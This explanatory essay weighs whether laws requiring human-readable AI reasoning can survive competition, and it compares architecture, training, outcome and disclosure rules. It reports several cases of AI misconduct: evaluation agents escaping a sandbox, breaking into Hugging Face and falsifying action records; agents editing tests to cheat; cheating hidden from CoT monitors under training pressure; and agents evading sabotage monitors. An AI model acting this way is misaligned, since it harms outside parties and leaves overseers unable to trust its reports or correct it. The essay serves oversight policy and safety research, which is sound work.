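# Can mandates for human-readable AI reasoning survive competitive pressure?

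## What readable reasoning is and why anyone would require it

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is usually a short word or part of one. It picks each token by running all the text so far through a long series of calculations. Since 2024, the leading AI companies have built language models called reasoning models, which write a working text, or chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or take an action. Most of this text is in ordinary language, so people and other programs can read it. A readable-reasoning mandate is any binding rule that requires AI developers to keep the chain of thought readable.

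Developers adopted chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning because models solve harder problems when they write out their steps, not as a safety measure. Being able to read those steps was a by-product. A mandate would legally require what companies have so far done mainly because it is profitable, so the mandate would start to matter only when readable reasoning stopped being profitable.

### Why a model has to write things down

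Nearly all frontier systems use a design called the transformer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each pass through them, called a forward pass, produces one token. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a result from the last layer needs more work, the model has to output it as a token, which becomes part of the input to the next pass.

To track five cups in a row through a long list of rearrangements, most people would write down the new order after each one. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a formal version of this puzzle, in which a random guess is right one time in sixty. It proves that a transformer that runs only a fixed number of times cannot exceed a certain accuracy, the task's "ceiling", however it was trained. For the cup puzzle, the ceiling is no better than guessing once the list is long enough. The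 researchers also trained small transformers to write down the order as they went, and these solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 steps. When the researchers erased that text before the answer, accuracy fell to chance.

Accuracy on ordinary mathematics fell in a similar way when He and colleagues erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points on two standard tests. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, but shuffling the individual tokens did as much damage as erasing everything, so the models were relying on the content of the text.

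Earlier theory relates the number of reasoning steps a transformer writes to the problems it can solve. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a network of T logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that the model gains almost nothing if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but can solve new kinds of sequential problems if it grows in proportion to that length.

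These results hold for the standard design. A model with recurrent depth, which sends its input through some of the layers several times before producing a word, can take more steps without writing. The theorems also don't require the text to be honest or in English. They would still hold if a model did all its necessary writing in a private code.

### Reading the text, and keeping it worth reading

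A CoT monitor is a program, usually a language model itself, that reads an AI model's reasoning alongside its actions and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that such monitoring can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

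Monitoring a model's chain of thought (CoT) works because of how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to reason at length, developers reward the model for correct results. If they don't also grade its reasoning, the model has no incentive to make that reasoning look respectable. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers did grade the reasoning, cutting an agent's reward whenever a monitor caught "bad thoughts" about cheating in the CoT. The agents still cheated, but the monitor caught less of it.

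OpenAI had worried about this pressure before it ran that test. When it released o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the aim was to "protect it from supervision pressure in the long term". If customers could see the reasoning, they would complain about embarrassing lines, and the obvious response would be to train the model not to write them. Pachocki also gives a secondary, commercial reason, which is that hidden reasoning is harder for rivals to copy by distillation, that is, by training their own models on it. This is a company's account of its own motives two years later, so it deserves some caution, but the mechanism is plausible. A rule that made companies show raw reasoning to every customer could therefore spoil the reasoning it was meant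 to protect.

In July 2025 about forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a joint warning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". When models were caught cheating or sabotaging a task, their chain of thought had often stated the intent openly, in phrases like "Let's hack". The paper gives two explanations. On a hard enough task, the model has to reason in text because it has no other working memory. On easier tasks it only tends to, and that tendency can fade. Even when the model has to reason in text, its use of English is also just a tendency, learned from the vast amount of human writing it was first trained on.

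Korbak and colleagues expect the habit to weaken for several reasons. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift from normal language. Developers might grade the reasoning directly, to make it shorter or more polite. Even grading only the final answers could change the reasoning, since the same network writes both. New architectures might remove the need for text altogether. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the scores and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

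They do not ask for an unconditional promise to leave CoT alone, because some forms of training on the reasoning itself might make models much better behaved, and such a promise could rule those out. A mandate has to answer that objection, which comes from people who want CoT preserved.

Fourteen months later, part of the warning had come true. Pachocki, who had signed it, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

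### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented example of the text's usefulness dates from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, chiefly an internal one it never meant to release, on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent (a model that acts through software tools) was supposed to work alone in a sealed virtual computer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned a shared software service into a message board, reached the internet through it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

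Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that 1,200 agents used the message board and that 700 joined the attack.

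The agents' reasoning showed why they broke in, which a log of their actions would not have shown. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set, and they were looking for a way to pass off a cheat as a solution. An automated classification found that 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour hoped to learn how the scoring program worked, though METR did not have time to check those labels in detail. The reasoning also showed that the agents had not misunderstood their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

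The agents also falsified records of their actions in at least 7% of the transcripts, though these were all small tests as far as METR could find. Yet they seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen it. METR is not sure why, but one of its guesses is that OpenAI's practice of not training on CoT had left the models unconcerned about who might read it. If so, the policy behind o1-preview helped here, because the reasoning was in places more reliable than the recorded actions.

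Even so, the investigators struggled because the transcripts were so long that they had to hand most of the reading to other AI models, which made mistakes and missed important details. Greenblatt considered the use of natural language one of the few things that made the job easier, but thought it probably would not last.

It is harder to say whether monitoring would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had CoT monitors but was not running them on these evaluations. It now says its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But by then it had used hindsight to improve its monitors on this kind of behaviour, and METR's agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

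An alarm is also useful only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted an alert from a conventional security tool on June 27. OpenAI's technical report confirms that responders traced the alert to the ExploitGym agents and their message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that CoT monitoring offers little practical protection, because spotting misbehaviour in one transcript is different from raising the right alarm across millions.

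That goes too far, since OpenAI did search the reasoning from millions of past runs and found that the bad habits had grown during training, although it did this only afterwards. The incident is strong evidence that readable reasoning helps people find out what happened and why, and weaker evidence that it would have stopped anything. OpenAI has since required CoT monitoring for training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

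### What the text can leave out

All of this depends on faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the result. Researchers have known for years that it is imperfect. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models began to favour (A), but their written explanations gave other reasons and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

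Barez and colleagues use results like this to argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model reached its answer. They accept its use for communication, but would not treat it as an explanation until someone had checked it against the model's internal workings.

A doctor or a judge who wants to know why a model recommended something seems to need text that accurately reflects the model's computation. A monitor only needs the text to reveal misbehaviour often enough to be useful, and a partial or muddled account can do that. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which links the computation to the text, from monitorability, which links the text to its reader. Good results on one do not establish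 the other.

How well a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer also depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues point out that most tests of faithfulness use simple questions. A model can often answer these without writing anything, so its explanation may play no part in producing the answer. But in a break-in that takes several days and hundreds of agents, at least some of the planning has to be written out.

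The critics' point still limits what a monitor can prove. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, that is good evidence, but a transcript with no such statement doesn't rule out cheating. The plan may have been simple enough to form without text, or the model may have left it out. Korbak and colleagues warn against a false sense of safety for this reason. A regulator who treated a clean transcript as proof of good conduct would be making the mistake Barez and colleagues describe.

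### Who gains and who pays

Labs have their own reasons to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI used the chain of thought to find out which of its training tasks had been rewarding cheating. It badly needed to know because, after the incident, it paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, with what it calls "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

But the systems the agents broke into belonged largely to other people. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists further incidents from the same year. OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped a test environment and hacked several companies. The victims had no say in how developers built those models. They would gain from better monitoring without paying for it, and so would everyone whose systems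 a future agent might reach.

A lab that keeps its models' reasoning readable pays for the monitors and gives up whatever it could have gained from a design that thinks less in text. That gain could be large, since plain English is an inefficient medium for a machine. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a smaller, cheaper model can perform better if it does more of its thinking internally. A lab that considers only its own interests will therefore give up readable reasoning sooner than the public would want, and sooner still if it expects a competitor to do so first.

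## Choosing what the rule requires

A legislator who wants labs to keep reasoning readable for longer than suits them needs a rule that inspectors can check, because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the same chain of thought is readable. An architecture rule limits the model's design, and a training rule limits how the developer trains it. An outcome rule leaves both to the developer but requires the finished model to reach a set level of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect and understand a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. A disclosure rule only requires the developer to report.

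The industry already has a voluntary version of each. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends that companies publish monitorability tests, avoid training the CoT to "look nice", prefer designs that need written text for long reasoning, and use monitorability scores to guide their decisions. The middle two recommendations begin with "all else equal", and the brief adds that other considerations may override them. A lab that finds a cheaper design that doesn't need written text can therefore adopt it and still comply with the brief. A binding rule would have to omit "all else equal", and much would then depend on how the drafter words the rest.

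### Limiting the design

An architecture rule might read:

> A developer shall not train a general-purpose model whose opaque serial depth exceeds [two] times that of the reference model named in the schedule.

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of step-by-step computation a model can do without writing anything readable. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, gives an exact definition based on circuit depth, a measure from theoretical computer science.

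A computation can be drawn as a wiring diagram in which each junction does one small operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Junctions on separate branches can run at the same time, but each junction along a route can run only after the one before it. The depth of the diagram is the number of junctions on its longest route. Adding four numbers takes a depth of two, because the machine can add two pairs at once and then add the two totals. Adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

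Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a simple cut-off function, which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the cut-off, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps. The output multiplies and adds, which takes another 3, so the depth is 9.

For a language model, someone must also mark the points in the diagram that a person can read. In an ordinary model these are the tokens. If f(u) is the function that produces a readable point u from the readable points before it, then:

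opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(f(u)) over all readable points u

Here Depth means the depth of the shallowest diagram of reasonable size that computes the function. The size limit excludes a huge table of stored answers, which would otherwise count as shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest diagram for a real model, so people calculate an upper limit on Depth instead.

At Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for a standard transformer:

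depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token inside a layer, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean "round up". In a toy model with L = 50, d = 4,096 and S = 32,768, the two logarithms are 12 and 15, so each layer contributes 48 + 15 + 17 = 80 steps. The table compares this model with two variants that have the same layers.

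| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 50 × 80 | 4,000 |
| Same model, running all its layers four times per token | 4 × 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Same model, feeding its internal state back for 1,000 steps without writing | 1,000 × 4,000 | 4,000,000 |

The ordinary model also performs about four million steps in a row over its 1,000 tokens, but a monitor gets a new token to read after every 4,000 steps. With the third design, a form of latent reasoning, the monitor gets nothing to read until the end. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a model can store internal numbers in a lasting memory, read them back in a later session and build on them, its size and the length of its text are not enough to set a limit on its depth.

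This appeals to regulators because anyone with the design, the training plan and the intended use can do the calculation before training starts. The inspector checks how the system is built without having to wait to see how it behaves, as with rules that require shipowners to fit particular equipment.

#### Where to put the ceiling

The gap between the second and third rows lets the drafter choose how strict to make the ceiling. A ceiling of twice the ordinary model's depth would forbid four loops, while a ceiling of ten times would allow them but still be a hundred times too low for the latent reasoner. Standard designs would not soon reach either limit, since Sheffield and colleagues estimate that their depth will double only every three to four years if past trends continue.

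It is unclear whether a few loops do enough harm to justify the stricter ceiling. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small looped models at four, six and eight loops. When the monitor read only the CoT and the models were trying to conceal something, extra loops made the models harder to monitor on logic, science and engineering questions. Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. This matters now because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a looped design, as *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* discusses.

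A generous ceiling would also avoid catching some models for depth that doesn't matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, scores far above similar models because each of its 61 layers runs two long but trivial normalising routines. At 100 steps each, these add 12,200 to its depth. Each routine handles only 16 numbers and contains nothing the model has learned, so it could not hide any thinking. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their own definition. Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is deeper because it carries information from token to token differently from a standard transformer, which does worry them somewhat.

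The rule must also specify the counting method. For one small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, DeepMind's researchers get 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their automatic calculator. Sheffield and colleagues, who allow each junction to do more, get 1,954. If the statute gave only a number, lawyers could pick whichever method suited them. The sample clause therefore uses a multiple of a named reference model's count and applies the same method to both models, as Sheffield and colleagues recommend for designs that companies keep secret.

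#### What counts as readable

The hardest drafting problem is deciding which points in the diagram a person can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit they have no clean formal answer. They suggest testing whether people can use the text to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or looking at what the developer trained that text to do.

Sheffield and colleagues develop the second idea into three conditions. The model must first have learned to produce that kind of output by imitating material people can understand. The developer must not add new symbols or signals that weren't learned this way, or re-engineer the model to treat words as a container for some other kind of data. The last condition rules out a form of literal compliance in which a developer converts the model's internal state into English passages after each step and back again before the next. Every step would then end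 in text, but the text would serve only to carry the internal state.

A drafter could avoid these judgements by counting any point as readable if little information passes through it. This test is easier to specify formally, but it would allow a model to reason in a compact invented code.

Even a well-drafted clause leaves a lot out. For example, an ordinary model's opaque serial depth does not change if its written reasoning decays into gibberish during training. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to stay legible but decided against it, partly because nobody could judge legibility before training and partly because developers would respond by training the reasoning to look like clean English.

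The measure also doesn't detect when a model gets better at thinking within the same number of steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with no written reasoning. That length doubles every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Even the slow end of the overall estimate implies tasks of almost ten minutes by 2030, and an architecture rule would allow all of that growth.

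A lab could also build a latent reasoner in private, use it to teach a shallow model, and then release the shallow model. The shallow model might pick up skills it could not have learned alone, such as hiding messages in its text. The sample clause therefore forbids training latent reasoners, not just selling them.

### Limiting the training

A training rule is concerned with what the developer rewards:

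> A developer shall not reward, penalise or select a model's outputs in training on the basis of what its chain of thought contains.

The main evidence for such a clause is the 2025 OpenAI experiment on penalising "bad thoughts". In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first measured how much access to a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect cheating. They used GPT-4o, an older model, to monitor what was then OpenAI's most advanced model during training, looking for two widespread ways of cheating on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could see the reasoning as well as the actions, but 60% when it could see only the actions and outputs.

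They then trained a less advanced agent on programming tasks deliberately made easy to cheat on. The agent had to make a set of tests pass, and it could edit the tests, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This let them identify cheating without relying on the monitor.

They trained one version of the agent only to pass the tests. It cheated more and more, and its reasoning said so openly. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the CoT caught almost every case. They trained a second version to pass the tests without setting off that monitor. It produced more honest solutions than the first and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate. Its reasoning now read like that of a diligent programmer considering which files to check, and the monitor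 caught almost none of the cheating.

At first, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the other agent and cheated no more often. The researchers also let each agent try up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised agent's accepted solutions began to include much more cheating, while the other agent's did not. A lab that breaks a training rule may therefore see a real improvement for a while. Outside an experiment, the lab would have no independent record of cheating, so it could not tell when the agent had started hiding it.

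The experiment is limited because the cheating was simple and the monitor could not see the actions, which would have revealed much of the cheating. Baker and colleagues think more complicated schemes may be harder to carry out without reasoning about them openly, though they expect models to improve at this too.

A ban on grading the CoT would also leave many indirect pressures in place. If a developer penalises long reasoning to save money, the model may do more of its thinking internally. If customers see a summary of the reasoning and then choose between two answers, their choices put some pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI used the monitor's alerts to decide which faulty training tasks to repair, and Baker and colleagues point out that this could slowly favour whatever cheating the monitor missed. A lab that wanted to meet only the clause's literal terms could pay people to write tidy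 examples of reasoning for the model to imitate before reinforcement learning. A lab whose model reasoned entirely in latent space would comply fully, because there would be no text to grade.

Labs also break this kind of rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed reasoning text to the training signal and went unnoticed for a long time, affecting Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 among others. An earlier error had affected fewer of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid this. OpenAI has accidentally graded reasoning too, and published an analysis of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading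 CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis.

A drafter therefore has to decide whether an accidental breach is an offence. If every accidental breach brings a heavy penalty, engineers have a reason not to look for them. A duty to report them promptly, with penalties for concealment or repetition, would suit the incidents on record better.

### Setting a result the model must reach

Instead of regulating the causes of unreadable reasoning, an outcome rule tests for the effect:

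> A developer shall not use a model, inside or outside the company, unless an approved monitor detects at least [95] percent of the model's sabotage attempts in the approved tests.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed a rule of this type in 2026. Hubinger argued that labs' own risk reports depend heavily on the argument that current models cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor or an auditor noticing. That argument holds largely because models still have to discuss the details in their CoT. Hubinger therefore suggested that labs agree to deploy a model internally only if it still fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks undetected, even when testers try their best to elicit the ability. The agreement could begin as a joint statement and later become law.

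In the tests Hubinger had in mind, the model has an ordinary main task and a harmful side task, and a monitor of similar ability tries to catch it pursuing the second. The tests assess whether the model could get away with sabotage if it tried, not whether it would choose to. The monitor may use any technique the lab uses in practice, including tools that read the model's internal numbers. A lab that failed could improve its monitor or undo whatever had made the model harder to monitor. Hubinger hoped that people who disagree about latent reasoning could all accept such tests, because anyone who thinks better tools will make it safe would have a chance to prove it.

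One critic preferred an architecture rule but conceded that Hubinger's would be better than nothing. The critic's first objection was that the test comes after many people have spent months on the model, when the company wants to use it. They would argue about whether the testers pushed too hard and whether a hurried improvement to the monitor is enough, and these arguments would tend to end in favour of shipping. Hubinger's remedy of undoing the change could mean repeating an enormously expensive training run, so the critic expected labs to settle for a partial repair.

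The critic's second objection was that sabotage tests cover only behaviour that someone has thought to test for. People reading a CoT can notice things they were not looking for. They can also learn a model's motives, as in the Hugging Face investigation, and no pass mark for sabotage detection would measure that.

Hubinger replied that it is easier to get a fashionable design removed from the next training run with clear evidence that it harms monitoring than on suspicion alone. The critic agreed that evidence helps but doubted that it would arrive in time. A new design might not change the model's ability to think without text at first, but make that ability grow faster afterward.

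Suppose an old and a new design can both manage three-minute tasks without writing out their reasoning, and that this length doubles every year with the old design and every six months with the new one. They get the same score on the first test. Two years later the old design can manage 12-minute tasks and the new one 48-minute tasks, and by then the lab has built its tools and its next models around the new design.

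Both can be right, because Hubinger is talking about persuading a company, where evidence surely helps, while the critic is concerned with when that evidence arrives, a problem an outcome rule alone doesn't solve well. A drafter could combine the two by setting a ceiling on depth and letting a lab exceed it if the lab first shows, on a prototype, that monitoring still works. The evidence would then have to come before the expensive run. Because of the problem with trends, the permission should expire with each generation of models. The critic also favoured both kinds of commitment, and suggested that labs might publish their monitorability results instead of having to reach a set score, since a pass mark encourages gaming.

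A lab can game a required test in several ways, and the easiest is to make only a weak attempt to get the model past the monitor. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes a range of efforts, from simply asking the model to avoid the monitor, through refined instructions, to training it to succeed. A model that fails when only asked may succeed after training, so a clause that doesn't specify the level of effort lets the lab determine the result. However, the heaviest training may create an ability the model did not have. Hubinger called this the trickiest part of the proposal and suggested matching the effort to the pressure that the lab's normal training already puts on the model to evade monitors.

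The sample clause has another flaw, because a monitor that flags everything would detect 100 attempts in 100. The rule also needs to limit false alarms.

The rule also needs to require the lab to run the monitor it was tested with. Another participant in the exchange asked how anyone could still trust the labs' argument after OpenAI and Anthropic had both failed to catch serious incidents. OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The clause says "use" because a rule that applied only once a model was "deployed" might have missed those tests.

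### Requiring only a report

A disclosure rule leaves the developer free to choose any design:

> Every six months, a developer shall publish the opaque serial depth of its near-frontier models, their monitorability test results, and its policy on designs that reason without text.

The clause follows the Redwood proposal, which defines near-frontier models as general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier. This includes prototypes the company never intends to sell. Redwood Research includes them because public understanding has to keep up with new designs, and because a company can abandon a bad design more cheaply while it is still small. The company would also say what evidence would convince it that a deeper design was safe to use, and roughly how much of its research effort goes into such designs. Outside experts would check the reports and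 run their own tests.

The proposal does not ask companies to publish their models' raw reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum also declines to recommend publishing it, for much the same reason that OpenAI gives for hiding o1-preview's raw reasoning.

A rule of this kind could reveal any of the problems described so far, including slow trends that a single test misses, because it would produce a series of comparable figures. But a lab that published an alarming result would have complied in full, and could carry on unless customers or legislators acted. A lab could also hide one very deep model among dozens of shallow ones by reporting averages, so Redwood asks for the greatest depth among models in more than trivial use, as well as the typical figure. Redactions to protect trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the details of a new design are what a company will most want to keep private.

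### One model under four rules

Suppose a lab builds the looped model from the table above, with 50 layers that run four times for each token. The reference model is the ordinary 50-layer transformer. The lab never grades what the CoT says, but to save money it reduces the reward a little for every extra token of reasoning. When the finished model is asked to commit sabotage without being noticed, it gets past the monitor 3 times in 100. After testers train it to evade the monitor, it gets past 16 times in 100. False alarms are rare throughout, and the lab publishes all these figures on time.

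| Rule | Deciding fact | Verdict | When the lab learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture: at most 2 times the reference depth | 16,000 against 4,000 | Breaks the rule | Before training |
| Training: no grading of what the CoT contains | Penalty for length only | Complies | When it plans the training |
| Outcome: monitor catches at least 95 in 100 | 97 when asked, 84 after training | Depends on the test the rule names | After training |
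| Disclosure: publish the figures | All published | Complies | At each reporting date |

Small changes in wording would reverse several of these verdicts. The model would satisfy the architecture rule if the ceiling were ten times the reference depth. The lab would have broken the training clause if that clause also covered the length of the reasoning. However, penalising length is a common way to save money, and it is less certain to do harm than penalising content.

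The outcome rule comes closest to testing what the public wants to know, but it gives two results, both only after the lab has paid for the whole training run. Under the combined rule, with a ceiling of twice the reference depth, the lab would have needed permission to use four loops. The lab would first have had to train a small looped prototype to evade the monitor and show the regulator the result, while it could still return to one loop at little expense.

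## Working out what readable reasoning costs

The lab in the last example could return to one loop cheaply at the prototype stage, but it would still lose whatever the extra loops would have earned once the model was on sale. That loss is part of the monitorability tax, the extra cost or lost performance a developer accepts to keep a model monitorable. Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the kind of agreement or law needed depends on how large this tax is compared with the benefit to society. Companies might keep a promise to each other if the tax is small, but probably not if it is large.

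A lab that keeps reasoning readable pays for monitors and for the computing that writes the text, and it gives up cheaper latent designs and some ways of training. These costs overlap, so a drafter can't simply add them up. If written reasoning costs a lab $60 and a latent design could do the same thinking for $20, the mandate costs the lab $40, because the lab would have spent $20 anyway.

### Writing the steps out

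Each token of reasoning takes a full pass through the model, just as each token of the answer does. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) estimates what this costs for small agents that solve problems with tools. Its text-only agent with 14 billion parameters used about 67 trillion operations per question. The paper assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2.50 an hour and runs at a tenth of its peak speed, which gives about $470 for a million questions. A frontier agent that works on one task for hours costs more to run because it uses a far larger model and writes far more.

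Text also takes up memory, because the model stores a record of every earlier token and reads it at each step. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) lists this growing record as a drawback of written reasoning that a model can avoid by looping through its layers.

Researchers turned to latent reasoning partly because many written tokens seemed wasted. A model uses nearly the same amount of computation on each token in a chain of thought, even though most only keep the sentence fluent and a few depend on a difficult decision.

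### Feeding back the numbers instead of a word

A language model ends each pass with a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, which it normally uses to choose the next token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut that skips this choice and feeds the hidden state straight back in as the next input. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to generating text and gives its answer.

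A word commits the model to one option, while a hidden state can represent several at once. One of the logic puzzles asked about a character called Alex, who belonged to four made-up categories. After one silent step, the model slightly favoured "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two, it gave a probability of 0.87 to a branch leading from a different category. Hao and colleagues compare this to a search that follows several routes in parallel.

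They taught GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, in stages. They began with ordinary written solutions, then replaced one more written step with silent steps at each stage. The table gives its accuracy, with the average number of tokens or silent steps in brackets.

| Task | Written reasoning | Coconut | Same staged training, no silent steps | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
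| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 42.9% (25.0) | 34.1% (8.2) | 21.6% (2.3) | 16.5% (2.2) |
| Simple logic (ProntoQA) | 98.8% (92.5) | 99.8% (9.0) | 99.9% (3.0) | 93.8% (3.0) |
| Logic with planning (ProsQA) | 77.5% (49.4) | 97.0% (14.2) | 95.5% (8.2) | 76.7% (8.2) |

Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written reasoning on the planning puzzles, but its silent steps explain little of that gap. A model that went through the same staged training and then answered immediately did nearly as well. Hao and colleagues suggest that a lack of computing capacity may not have held models back on the logic tasks. The silent steps clearly helped on mathematics, but written reasoning still scored almost nine points higher, using three times as many tokens.

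Coconut also needed text to learn. When the researchers skipped the stages and trained the model on silent steps from the start, it scored 14.4% in mathematics, no better than a model that did no reasoning. The training is also hard to speed up, because each silent step must be computed after the one before it.

Later researchers tried the method on larger models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces it in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and Zou and colleagues trained Coconut versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the Coconut versions scored 51.4% and 61.2%. The same models trained on ordinary written solutions scored 78.2% and 83.8%.

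### Running the same layers again

A model with recurrent depth still produces text one token at a time, but it does more computation before each token. In 2025 this was still an academic experiment. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two layers turn the text into internal numbers, four form a block that can repeat, and the last two turn the result into a token. The block starts from random numbers and receives the encoded text again on every loop, which keeps the process stable. With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of loops during training so that users could choose it when running the model.

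Huginn solved none of the GSM8k problems with one loop, but with 32 loops it solved 35% under strict marking and 42% under lenient marking. An early version scored about five times as high on these problems as an otherwise identical model without loops trained on the same amount of text, but it also did far more calculation for every word.

Because of that extra calculation, even a small looped model can take a lot of computing to train. Training Huginn took nearly as much as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion parameters, still solved 62% of the same problems under strict marking. But OLMo 2 had learned from five times as much text, and more carefully chosen text, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is better.

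Loops also multiply the waiting time, and standard software stores a separate record of the text for each one, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out. Geiping and colleagues could cap that record without much harm, but this didn't remove the wait. In their speed test, cited in *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026), Huginn produced 726 tokens a second with 8 loops, 380 with 16 and 201 with 32. Going from 16 loops to 32 left its accuracy on a test of science facts at about 93.5%.

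Letting the model stop early on easy words should save time, but it doesn't always. Le and colleagues report that the released software for Ouro, another looped model, selects the early answer but still runs all the remaining loops.

Whether looping layers is worthwhile therefore depends on which resource is limited. In one comparison that Le and colleagues analyse, two models trained on the same amount of text and ran 24 layers per token. The model that used 12 layers twice averaged 34.3% on mathematics problems, against 29.3% for the one with 24 separate layers, but it was worse at predicting ordinary text. A version that used four layers six times fell 4.5 points behind on mathematics. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) describes the same pattern in comparisons with equal computation, where looped models do worse on knowledge but match or beat unlooped ones on reasoning.

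Loops look better when memory is limited, as on a phone. MobileLLM, a model with 125 million parameters, gained 0.7 points on common-sense questions when it used each of its 30 layers twice. On an iPhone 13, its running time rose only from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds, while a model with 60 separate layers took 29.0 milliseconds.

Some newer designs also reduce computation. One lets the number of loops vary by token, and it beat an ordinary model by 0.6 points with about three-quarters of the computation. However, *Parcae* (2026) finds, in models of 140 and 370 million parameters, that the benefit of adding loops after training levels off predictably.

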